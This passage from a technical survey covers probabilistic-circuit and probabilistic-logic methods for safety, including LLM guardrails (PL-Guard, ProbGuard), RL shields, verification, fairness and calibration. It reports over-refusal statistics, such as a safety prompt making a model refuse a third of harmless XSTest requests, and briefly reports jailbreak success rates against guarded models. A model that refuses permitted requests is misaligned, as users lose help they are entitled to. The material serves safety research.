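ProbLog multiplies the two probabilities and gets about 0.54. If any rule for unsafe answers has a probability above 0.5, PL-Guard has the language model refuse or rewrite. If none does, but a rule for needless refusals has a probability above 0.5, as in this example, PL-Guard has the model answer helpfully. Otherwise, PL-Guard leaves the draft unchanged.

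Chatterji and colleagues tested this on XSTest, a benchmark with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, many of which only sound dangerous. All four methods used Phi-3, a model with 14 billion parameters, and a separate language model scored the answers:

| Method | Harmful answers to unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 alone | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Safety policy in the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
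| Phi-3 as a judge of its own drafts | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful answers than the judge but refused 23 more harmless requests. Whether that is a good trade depends on the application. A developer could change the 0.5 threshold, but the test used only that setting, so it doesn't show whether PL-Guard would still beat the judge at the same refusal rate.

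PL-Guard uses only the score of the strongest rule, even though exact inference could compute the probability that at least one rule applies. This keeps many weak signals from adding up to an alarm. For example, its detailed policy has eight rules for unsafe answers. If each applied independently with probability 0.1, at least one would apply with probability 0.57, which is above the threshold, while the strongest rule's score would be only 0.1. The alarm would be justified if the 0.1s were real probabilities. Avoiding it makes sense only because they are raw scores, which Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge they have not calibrated.

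### ProbGuard: sampling instead of logic

*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that an answer a language model has just begun will end up unsafe. This probability is a sum over possible continuations, like the one that steering methods approximate with a hidden Markov model, but ProbGuard uses no tractable surrogate and no rules. Huang and colleagues sampled 16 continuations of each partial answer and had a trained judge model score them. They then trained a neural network to predict the average score from the language model's next-token probabilities at each step so far.

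Sixteen samples give only a rough target. Even if all 16 continuations are safe, the true risk could be as high as 17% at 95% confidence. Targets from 16 samples and targets from 128 samples gave different safe-or-unsafe decisions in 3.6% of cases.

ProbGuard's predictions still matched the targets well. For one language model and dataset, the mean squared difference was 0.014, compared with 0.115 for the best of 13 other methods. On two sets of prompts, six jailbreak attacks succeeded 54% and 38% of the time on average, and ProbGuard cut each attack's success rate to at most 1% after seeing only the first ten tokens. Those prompts were all harmful, so this test did not measure how many harmless answers ProbGuard would cut off. The judge's mistakes also affect the targets, and the judge disagreed with the dataset's labels in about 6% of cases.

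ProbGuard seems the better starting point for estimating risk. Its predictions are approximate, but it was trained on what the language model went on to write, whereas PL-Guard calculates exactly from scores that nobody has checked against outcomes. ProbGuard's drawback is that a developer who disagrees with a prediction has no rule or fact to correct.

### Shields for agents that learn

A reinforcement learning agent learns a policy, which gives each action $a$ a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ in each situation $s$. A traditional shield blocks any action that breaks a safety rule, which requires every action to count as either safe or unsafe. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, drop this requirement. A neural network turns camera images or other sensor data into probabilities of facts, and a ProbLog program computes the probability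 that each action is safe. The shielded policy is the original policy conditioned on safety:

$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)\; \pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} P(\text{safe} \mid s, a')\; \pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

Suppose an inspection robot drives through a tunnel, and its network gives a probability of 0.5 that something is blocking the way. If the way is blocked, driving on causes a crash, slowing down causes one with probability 0.2, and stopping never does.

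| Action | Original policy | Probability of safety | Product | Shielded policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.448 |
| Slow down | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.403 |
| Stop | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.149 |

The products add up to 0.67, the probability that the original policy is safe. The shield raises it to 0.736. Yang and colleagues prove that the shield never lowers this probability. The increase equals the variance of the safety probabilities under the original policy, divided by their mean, here 0.0441/0.67 = 0.066.

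That is a modest improvement, and driving on is still the most likely action. *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that these shields make risky actions rarer but still allow some. Blocking every action with a safety probability below 0.8 would have raised the robot's safety to 0.925.

The theorem also measures safety by the shield's own model. Suppose the tunnel is in fact clear, and the rules leave out a vehicle behind the robot, which will hit the robot half the time the robot stops. Although the calculation is still exact, the shield lowers the probability that the robot is safe from 0.95 to 0.925, because it makes the robot more likely to stop.

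Yang and colleagues combined the shield with a penalty for unsafe policies during training, and proved that training converges to an optimal policy if the safety information is perfect in every situation. In tests on three simple video games with sensors over 99% accurate, their agents broke the safety rules 51% less often than unshielded agents and 25% less often than agents with a traditional shield, and scored slightly higher than both. In the car racing game, agents with a traditional shield broke the rules 18% more often than unshielded agents, even with perfect sensors, because the sensors did not capture the car's momentum.

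Looking further ahead helps, but the circuits grow quickly. In a version of Pacman, a shield that looked one step ahead had a circuit of size 116 and took 0.01 seconds to evaluate. Looking two steps ahead cut violations by about a fifth. Looking four steps ahead required a circuit of size 373,676 that took 27 seconds to evaluate, which is far too long for a game.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this growth by learning the long-term part. The agent chooses among routines, such as driving to the next junction. The safety of a routine is the expected product of the safety of its steps, so a routine of 20 steps that are each safe with probability 0.99 is safe with probability 0.82. ProbLog still computes the safety of each step exactly, and a neural network learns from experience to predict the product. On a map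 where the vehicle sometimes repeats its last move instead of making the one the agent chose, this led to 98% fewer violations than a one-step shield when the network was trained in advance, and 75% fewer when it learned along with the agent. The tests assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors. The method looks further ahead than the one-step shield but loses that shield's formal property, because the prediction for a whole routine is not exact.

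### The probability that a network breaks a rule

Before deploying a neural network, an engineer may want to know how often it will violate a requirement. Weighted model counting cannot answer this directly if the inputs are continuous. *Weighted model integration* extends it by replacing the weight of each satisfying assignment with an integral:

$$\mathrm{WMI}(\Delta, w) = \sum_{\mu \text{ satisfies } \Delta} \int_{\mu} w_\mu(x)\, dx.$$

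Here the formula $\Delta$ can contain linear inequalities as well as yes-or-no variables. Each assignment $\mu$ determines which inequalities hold, which defines a region with flat sides, and $w_\mu$ is the density on that region.

This suits networks made of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network monitors temperature $x$ and vibration $y$, both uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Its one hidden unit computes $\max(0, x + y - 1)$, and it raises an alarm if the result is above 0.5. The requirement is an alarm whenever $x > 0.8$. There are two ways to violate it:

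- The unit outputs 0, because $x + y \le 1$. Within $x > 0.8$, this region has area 0.02.
- The unit outputs a positive number no greater than 0.5. This region has area 0.1.

The probability of a violation is therefore 0.12. High temperatures ($x > 0.8$) have probability 0.2, so the network misses $0.12/0.2 = 60\%$ of them.

In *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024) used exact integration to check a network that predicts from working hours, experience and hourly wage whether someone earns more than $35,000 a year. The network was about 90% accurate, but the checks found problems that the accuracy figure did not show. Increasing any input should never make a high income less likely, yet one version of the network broke this rule for one input across 20% of the input space. Another version, trained on data in which women had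 lower wages, learned to favour men even though sex was not an input. The figure for this bias is exact only for a model of the population, which Morettin and colleagues learned from 10,000 artificial records.

The income network has two hidden layers of eight units, or roughly 110 parameters. Each of the 16 units can be on or off, so there can be up to 65,536 regions, and computing the volume of a region gets harder as the number of inputs grows. Phi-3, the model used in PL-Guard, has more than 100 million times as many parameters and is small by the standards of 2026. Morettin and colleagues call scaling beyond very simple models an open challenge. They suggest computing bounds instead, since a lower bound above the required probability is enough to verify a property.

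*Taming Discrete Integration via the Boon of Dimensionality* (2020) applied approximate counting to larger problems, using ApproxMC on neural network verification formulas with around 100,000 variables. Exact tools such as c2d and D4 could not handle these formulas, partly because these tools do not efficiently support counting over only some of a formula's variables.

### Searching for discrimination

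Fairness checks usually assume that a decision-maker knows everything about an applicant. Selvam, Van den Broeck and Choi (2022), in *Certifying Fairness of Probabilistic Circuits*, also consider decisions based on partial information. Let $d$ be a favourable decision, $x$ some sensitive attributes and $y$ any other known facts. They form a *discrimination pattern* if revealing $x$ changes the probability of $d$ by more than a threshold $\delta$:

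$$|P(d \mid x, y) - P(d \mid y)| > \delta.$$

If an applicant's chance of getting a loan drops from 60% to 48% once the bank learns her sex, the score is 0.12.

A circuit computes each of these probabilities exactly, whichever facts are missing. The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the number of features, so the search builds patterns one fact at a time and uses bounds to skip groups that cannot exceed the threshold. It either finds every pattern or proves that there are none. Random sampling finds patterns faster but can't prove that none exist.

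Selvam and colleagues trained circuits on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in the United States, after applying a standard procedure for removing bias. In one circuit, the rates of favourable decisions differed by only 1.9 percentage points between groups, and the circuit would have passed common fairness tests. It still had 659 patterns with scores above 0.05, the highest being 0.225. Such lists can often be shortened. In another COMPAS model, a single pattern accounted for 512 of the 1,164 patterns with scores above 0.1, because adding any further facts to it did not remove the discrimination.

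A proof that a circuit has no discrimination patterns applies only to that circuit. The circuit is the right thing to check if a bank uses it to make decisions, but if it only imitates another system, that system could still discriminate.

### Systems that change over time

Probabilistic model checking answers questions about a whole course of events, such as how likely a system is ever to reach a dangerous state. In the simplest case, the system is a Markov chain, which moves between states with fixed probabilities. If $p_s$ is the probability of reaching danger from state $s$, then $p_s$ is 1 in a dangerous state, 0 in any state from which danger is unreachable, and otherwise

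$$p_s = \sum_t P(s, t)\, p_t.$$

Salmani and Derkinderen note that this gives a system of linear equations about as large as the number of states.

Take the two detectors with the lasting power failures from the hidden Markov model: if the power is on, it is off the next day with probability 0.001, and if it is off, it stays off with probability 0.5. A hazard occurs each day with probability 0.01. At the end of each day, the owner retires the system with probability 0.001, so it lasts about 1,000 days on average. The probability of ever missing a hazard satisfies

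$$
\begin{aligned}
p_{\text{on}} &= 0.000025 + 0.999975 \times 0.999\,(0.999\,p_{\text{on}} + 0.001\,p_{\text{off}}), \\
p_{\text{off}} &= 0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.999\,(0.5\,p_{\text{on}} + 0.5\,p_{\text{off}}).
\end{aligned}
$$

The solution is $p_{\text{on}} \approx 0.043$. Treating the days as independent, each with a 0.001 chance of a power failure, would give only 0.034, because this leaves out failures that last several days.

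Model checkers can also leave some choices open, such as what an operator will do, and compute the highest probability of danger over all possible choices. This fits Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal to check a specification against a whole set of human behaviours.

The main obstacle is the number of states, which can grow exponentially with the number of parts. Merging states that behave alike, known as bisimulation minimisation, can reduce this number greatly. It can exploit the same symmetry as lifted inference, so 30 identical detectors need only 31 states. There is no obvious way to do this for a language model, since its next token can depend on the entire text so far. An engineer would have to describe an AI agent by a few broad states, such as "working", "waiting for approval" and "acting without approval", and estimate the probabilities of moving between them. The answer would then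 depend on whether those estimates were accurate in use.

### Exact answers from inaccurate inputs

All these methods are open to the objection that exact inference does not correct inaccurate inputs, so its results can still be wrong. In the balloon example, a small change in one input would have changed the verdict. PL-Guard corrected the needless refusal because 0.867 × 0.621 is above 0.5. If the language model had given the benign context a probability of 0.57 instead of 0.621, the product would have been 0.494 and the refusal would have stood.

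Defenders of these systems can reply that separate parts are easier to inspect and repair. Chatterji and colleagues describe a request for someone else's official record, which XSTest labels unsafe. PL-Guard let the answer through, and its record of the decision shows that the language model had put the probability that the request was harmful at only 0.060 and the probability that the answer was harmful at 0.107. The logic worked correctly, but the facts it received did not capture the threat to privacy. Chatterji and colleagues suggest adding facts about other people's records and the user's authorisation, which requires no retraining. A single neural judge that made the same mistake would give a developer much less information about the cause.

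This is an advantage, though so far it has mostly helped to explain errors. Chatterji and colleagues leave the new facts and the calibration of the scores to future work. Making the rules more detailed, from 4 facts to 16, cut harmful answers from 2.0% to 0.5% and needless refusals from 16.4% to 14.4%, but using 24 facts brought no further improvement.

Calibrating each probability separately would also not be enough. Suppose the language model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "the request is harmful" and 0.6 to "the answer is harmful", both perfectly calibrated. ProbLog treats the facts as independent and computes a probability of 0.36 that both are true, so PL-Guard lets the answer through. But harmful answers mostly follow harmful requests. If the two always occur together, the correct probability is 0.6 and PL-Guard should have stepped in. The separate probabilities are consistent with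 any joint probability from 0.2 to 0.6. To narrow this range, developers would have to label examples for both facts together and add the dependence to the program, just as the engineer had to add the shared power supply.

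## Model error and calibration in exact models

Exact inference passes an error in its inputs straight on to the answer. Suppose the engineer gives the power failure a probability of 0.001, but the supply really fails with probability 0.002. Exact inference returns 3.4975 × 10⁻⁵ for a missed hazard, as before, while the true rate is

$$0.01 \times (0.002 + 0.998 \times 0.0025) = 4.495 \times 10^{-5},$$

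about 29% higher. The whole gap is model error.

The same mistake affects some answers more than others. Detector 1's true probability of missing a hazard is 5.19 × 10⁻⁴, only 2% above the computed 5.095 × 10⁻⁴, so an engineer who checked only detector 1's record would probably find nothing wrong. But a power failure causes 44% of missed hazards, not the computed 29%.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. An analyst sorts $n$ predictions into bins by stated probability, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin $B_m$, the analyst compares the average stated probability $\bar p_m$ with the share $\bar y_m$ of the events that happened:

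$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \big|\bar y_m - \bar p_m\big|.$$

Suppose a monitor puts the probability of a fault at 0.1 on 800 days and at 0.7 on 200 days. Faults follow on 80 of the 800 days, a rate of 0.1, and on 120 of the 200 days, a rate of 0.6. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the observed rate, weighted by each group's share of the days, so here it is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

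A monitor can have low calibration error and still not be useful. Faults occurred on 200 of the 1,000 days, so a monitor that gave 0.2 every day would have zero calibration error but wouldn't help anyone decide when to inspect. Averaging within a bin can also hide mistakes. If every prediction in a bin is 0.15, and faults occur 5% of the time in one building and 25% in another with equally many predictions, the bin's error is zero. Chance, however, can make a good model look miscalibrated. In a bin of 20 predictions of 0.5, even a perfect model shows an average gap of about 0.09 between the prediction and the observed fault rate.

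Calibration error is almost worthless as a measure for very rare events. A model that gave missed hazards a probability of zero would seem very well calibrated, with an error of only 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. A direct test at the 5% significance level would need about 950,000 occasions to have an even chance of detecting the 29% error, because over that many occasions the error raises the expected number of misses only from 33 to 43.

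### Corrupted and missing records

Maximum likelihood fits a circuit to its training records, including their noise. In *PeTeR*, Ciotinga, Dai and Choi (2026) measure how badly the resulting circuits perform on corrupted test records, and adjust trained circuits to perform better. Their method needs no data and uses two copies of the circuit. An adversary shifts one copy's probability towards records to which the other assigns low probability, and the method then changes the other copy's weights to make those records more probable. The adversary must stay within a fixed distance of the original circuit, which roughly limits how many variables it can change per record.

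These are average log-likelihoods, in nats, on NLTCS, a benchmark with 16 binary variables. The comparison method trains a robust circuit from scratch.

| Test records | Ordinary circuit | Earlier robust training | PeTeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −6.09 | −9.36 | −6.79 |
| One variable flipped at random | −8.41 | −10.13 | −8.04 |
| One variable flipped by an adversary | −11.26 | −10.91 | −9.31 |

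A single adversarial flip cuts the probability that the ordinary circuit gives a typical record by a factor of about 180. PeTeR reduces this drop but halves the typical probability of a clean record. Across seven datasets and three levels of corruption, it beat the earlier method in 10 of 21 adversarial tests, including six of the seven with a single flip. The adversarial flips target the ordinary circuit, so PeTeR may be more vulnerable to other flips.

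If corrupted records are rare, an accurate model should give them low probabilities, and raising those probabilities makes the model less accurate on clean data. Robust training makes sense when an engineer expects corrupted records once the model is in use. Ciotinga and colleagues measure likelihood, not calibration, so their results don't show whether the adjusted probabilities match observed frequencies any better.

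A circuit can sum over missing values exactly, but this gives the right answer only if the reason a value is missing has nothing to do with the value itself. Suppose the detectors' logger runs on the shared power supply, so a power failure erases every reading for that occasion. Summing over the missing readings then removes all evidence of power failures. The learned failure rate is zero, and the circuit gives a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ for a missed hazard, however long the log.

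### Inputs unlike the training data

Herold and von Gaisberg-Helfenberg, in *Probabilistic Circuits for Uncertainty Quantification*, recommend circuits as a framework for handling uncertainty and contrast them with deep networks that are often confident about unfamiliar data. Ventola, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know*, tested circuits and found that they share this fault, contrary to common belief. They trained a circuit to classify photographs of house numbers, then showed it photographs of scenes and objects. They rejected an image if the circuit's class probabilities were too evenly spread. With the threshold set to keep 95% of the house numbers, this rule rejected only 24% of the images from LSUN, a collection of scenes.

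Exact arithmetic can produce overconfidence when an image is unlike the training data. The circuit computes $p(x \mid y)$ for each class $y$ and applies Bayes' rule. If a strange image gets 10⁻⁸⁰ for one class and 10⁻⁹⁰ for the others, the rule still gives the first class a probability of almost 1, because dividing by the total removes the evidence that the image was strange.

Rejecting inputs with a low likelihood $p(x)$ also fails, because an unfamiliar input can have a high likelihood. Suppose a control room displays the state of 1,000 detectors, each of which works independently with probability 0.95. The most likely single display shows all of them working, and is about 10⁶⁴ times as probable as any particular display with 50 faults. But so many displays have about 50 faults that the operator almost always sees one of those, and the all-working display should appear with probability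 5 × 10⁻²³. If it does appear, the screen has probably frozen. A *typicality* test would catch this, because it also rejects inputs whose likelihood is much higher than usual.

Ventola and colleagues instead try to measure how much the circuit's answer depends on its individual parts. Monte Carlo dropout, a method from neural networks, switches off random connections, repeats the prediction many times and treats the spread of the results as uncertainty. In a circuit, one pass can compute this spread without sampling. If each input $N_i$ of a sum node $S$ survives with probability $q$, and the inputs are uncorrelated, then

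$$\mathbb{E}[S] = q\sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}[N_i], \qquad \mathrm{Var}[S] = q\sum_i w_i^2\big(\mathrm{Var}[N_i] + (1-q)\,\mathbb{E}[N_i]^2\big).$$

For a product node $P$ with independent inputs,

$$\mathrm{Var}[P] = \prod_i \big(\mathrm{Var}[N_i] + \mathbb{E}[N_i]^2\big) - \prod_i \mathbb{E}[N_i]^2.$$

Inputs that share nodes further down the circuit are correlated. *Tractable dropout inference* handles this correlation by using the circuit's known structure, bounding the correlation, or ignoring it. It also has to approximate the step from likelihoods to class probabilities.

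The method rejected more unfamiliar images. Its score for detecting LSUN images, averaged over all thresholds, rose from 30.3 to 81.8 out of 100, close to the 84.9 that Monte Carlo dropout reached with 100 passes. At one threshold, it wrongly rejected 13.2% of house-number images and accepted 10.2% of LSUN images. The ordinary circuit, at its best threshold, wrongly rejected 28.7% of house-number images and accepted 21.8% of LSUN images.

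However, this variance does not measure how much evidence supports the weights. In the missed hazard, the sum node for the power supply has two weighted inputs, 0.001 and 0.0024975. With $q = 0.9$, the standard deviation is about 26% of the mean, whether the engineer estimated the failure rate from a thousand checks or a million. The variance also depends on the dropout rate, which someone has to choose, so it may be useful for ranking inputs but is not an error bar.

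The improvement also seems to depend on the task. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested whole batches of records without class labels. Their own method records the likelihood at many nodes inside the circuit, averages each over the batch, and compares the averages with those the circuit implies. Multiplying compatible circuits gives the implied averages and their covariances exactly, so the test needs no extra data to set its threshold. They trained each circuit on one class of a dataset and tried to detect the others, aiming for 5% false alarms. Averages over five datasets were:

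| Method | False alarms, 1,000 samples from the circuit | False alarms, 1,000 real familiar records | Detection, 10 unfamiliar records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihoods at many nodes | 6.1% | 17.8% | 71.6% |
| Likelihood of the whole record | 5.1% | 44.6% | 27.6% |
| Typicality | 5.0% | 75.3% | 35.2% |
| Tractable dropout inference | 5.1% | 42.8% | 27.5% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two samples | 4.7% | 80.7% | 68.1% |

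Dropout inference did no better here than plain likelihood. The new method's 71.6% may be optimistic, because another table in the paper gives 36.9% for what appears to be the same detector. No method detected more than 12% on single records.

The false alarms are a clear case of model error. When the records are sampled from the circuit, every test has a false alarm rate close to its 5% target. On real records of the familiar class, false alarms become more frequent as the batch grows, because the circuit's distribution differs from the data's and larger batches make the difference easier to detect. Bhumika K and colleagues report false alarms in 82.3% of batches of 1,000 full-size images of handwritten digits. Rejecting these batches is technically correct, since they do not follow the circuit's distribution, but the operator wanted to know whether the data had changed.

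### Weights with a distribution

A Bayesian treatment replaces each uncertain weight with a distribution over its possible values. In Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Handling Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainties in Probabilistic Circuits*, this is a beta distribution. Starting from a uniform prior, $r$ failures and $s$ successes give the distribution Beta$(r+1, s+1)$, with mean and variance

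$$\mu = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{r+s+3}.$$

Suppose the power supply failed once in 1,998 checks. With a uniform prior, its estimated failure probability has a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.0007. If the other inputs are fixed, the probability of a missed hazard is 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard deviation of 0.7 × 10⁻⁵, and it is below 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ with 95% probability. Unlike the uncertainty estimate from dropout, this standard deviation shrinks as checks accumulate. But the prior matters a great deal for rare events. Here, the uniform prior made the estimated failure probability twice the observed rate of 0.0005.

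Cerutti and colleagues pass means and covariances up through the circuit. The covariances matter when several nodes depend on the same estimate. For example, if engineers estimate a single fault rate for both detectors, 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the probability that both are faulty has a relative standard deviation of about 40%. Treating the two rates as independent would give about 28%.

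As a last step, Cerutti and colleagues approximate the answer's distribution with another beta distribution that has the same mean and variance. In the power supply example, this approximation puts the 95% limit at 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is a little too low. So a circuit that gives exact answers for fixed weights can give approximate ones when the weights are uncertain.

### Weights in an interval

Engineers may know only a range for a weight, as in the earlier case of Knightian uncertainty. A *credal circuit* gives each sum node a set of allowed weights and returns the lowest and highest answers they permit. Suppose the power fails with a probability between 0.0005 and 0.002. In the circuit for the missed hazard, the branch for a power failure has the value 1 and the other has 0.0025, so the upper bound puts as much weight as possible on a failure and the lower bound as little as possible:

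$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{lower} &= 0.01 \times (0.0005 + 0.9995 \times 0.0025) \approx 3.00 \times 10^{-5}, \\
\text{upper} &= 0.01 \times (0.002 + 0.998 \times 0.0025) = 4.495 \times 10^{-5}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The whole interval lies below the 10⁻⁴ limit.

Mauá, Cozman and colleagues (2017) prove in *Credal Sum-Product Networks* that such bounds can be computed in polynomial time by solving a small optimisation problem at each sum node. Bounds on conditional expectations are NP-hard to compute in general, because the numerator and denominator must use the same weights. For example, the probability that the power had failed, given a missed hazard, lies between 0.17 and 0.44, but dividing separate bounds on the numerator and denominator would give a wider range, from 0.11 to 0.67. For a question about one variable, the problem is tractable if each internal node has at most one parent, as in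 the trees that most structure learners produce.

Intervals can also show which predictions are fragile. Mauá and colleagues trained a circuit on handwritten digits and measured how far its weights could shift before the predicted digit changed. The median was 0.0363 for correct predictions and 0.0029 for wrong ones. The gap between the two most probable digits was similar for both, at 0.0909 and 0.0880. The result is promising, but accuracy was 99.3% on about 350 test images, so each trial had only two or three errors. *Cascading Sum-Product Networks using Robustness* (Conaty, Martínez del Rincon and de Campos, 2018) uses the same measure to pass doubtful cases to another classifier.

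Missing data lead naturally to probability intervals. Suppose records of 1,000 hazards include one known power failure and four cases in which the state of the power is unknown. The failure rate in those records is between 0.001 and 0.005, so the probability of a missed hazard is between 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ and 7.5 × 10⁻⁵. *Learning Credal Sum-Product Networks* (Levray and Belle, 2019) builds this idea into LearnSPN by letting an incomplete record belong to several clusters at once.

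Bounds for a Bayesian network are harder, because the same table entry can appear at several places in the compiled circuit. Wijk, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits*, let each copy take a different value, which gives a guaranteed upper bound in one pass. In their example, at most 10% of patients have a severe strain of a disease. Half of these test positive, and between 40% and 80% have symptoms. Doctors treat a patient if the test and the symptoms agree. The bound on untreated severe cases is

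$$0.1 \times (0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.8) = 0.07,$$

which assumes that 40% of patients with a positive test have symptoms but 80% of those with a negative one do. With a single symptom rate, whatever its value, the answer is at most 0.05.

On 768 benchmark queries, the bound exceeded the exact maximum by 0.0018 on average. Wijk and colleagues also obtained bounds for 192 queries on which the exact method ran out of memory. The average excess is small for ordinary probabilities but about 50 times the probability of a missed hazard, so an engineer would need to check how tight the bound is for rare events.

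### Recalibration and conformal prediction

Two popular methods need no tractable model and work with any predictor, including a neural network. The first, recalibration, adjusts stated probabilities to match held-out records. For the monitor above, it would replace 0.7 with 0.6. If future days come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, 0.6 is right on average for that group, up to sampling error. But adjusting answers one at a time can make them inconsistent with each other. An engineer who corrected the probability of a missed hazard to 4.495 × 10⁻⁵ and left the rest of the model unchanged would still attribute 29% of misses to the power supply instead of 44%.

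Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers. A program takes $n$ labelled records that it did not use for training, and gives each a score that is higher the worse the model's prediction fits the true label. For an allowed error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score with rank

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

counting from the smallest. For a new input $X$, the set $C(X)$ contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the new record is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that every order of the $n+1$ records is equally likely, its score is equally likely to take any rank. Its true label $Y$ therefore satisfies

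$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

This holds however bad the model is, although a bad model produces large sets.

The guarantee is an average over all inputs, which is a serious weakness for rare hazards. Hazards occur on 1% of occasions, so a system that always answered "no hazard" would be right 99% of the time but miss every hazard. Engineers can set a separate threshold using only recorded hazards, but an error rate of 10⁻⁴ requires at least 9,999 of them. With fewer, the required rank exceeds $n$ and the prediction set must include every label.

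| Method | Result | Assumption about future data |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Probabilities that match average frequencies, up to sampling error | Same distribution as the held-out records |
| Conformal prediction | Sets that contain the true answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$ | Exchangeable with the held-out records |
| Bayesian weights | A distribution over the answer | Same graph and same unknown weights as in the past |
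| Credal circuit | Lower and upper bounds on the answer | Same graph, with weights inside the stated sets |

If the power supply ages and its failure rate rises from 0.001 to 0.002, the credal interval above still contains the true answer. The guarantees of recalibration and conformal prediction no longer hold, and a Bayesian analysis of a long record from when the supply was younger would give a wrong answer with high confidence. If floods have always occasionally disabled both detectors but nobody modelled them, the credal bounds can be too low because the circuit has no weight for a flood. The conformal guarantee still holds in this case because the held-out records contain floods at their usual rate.
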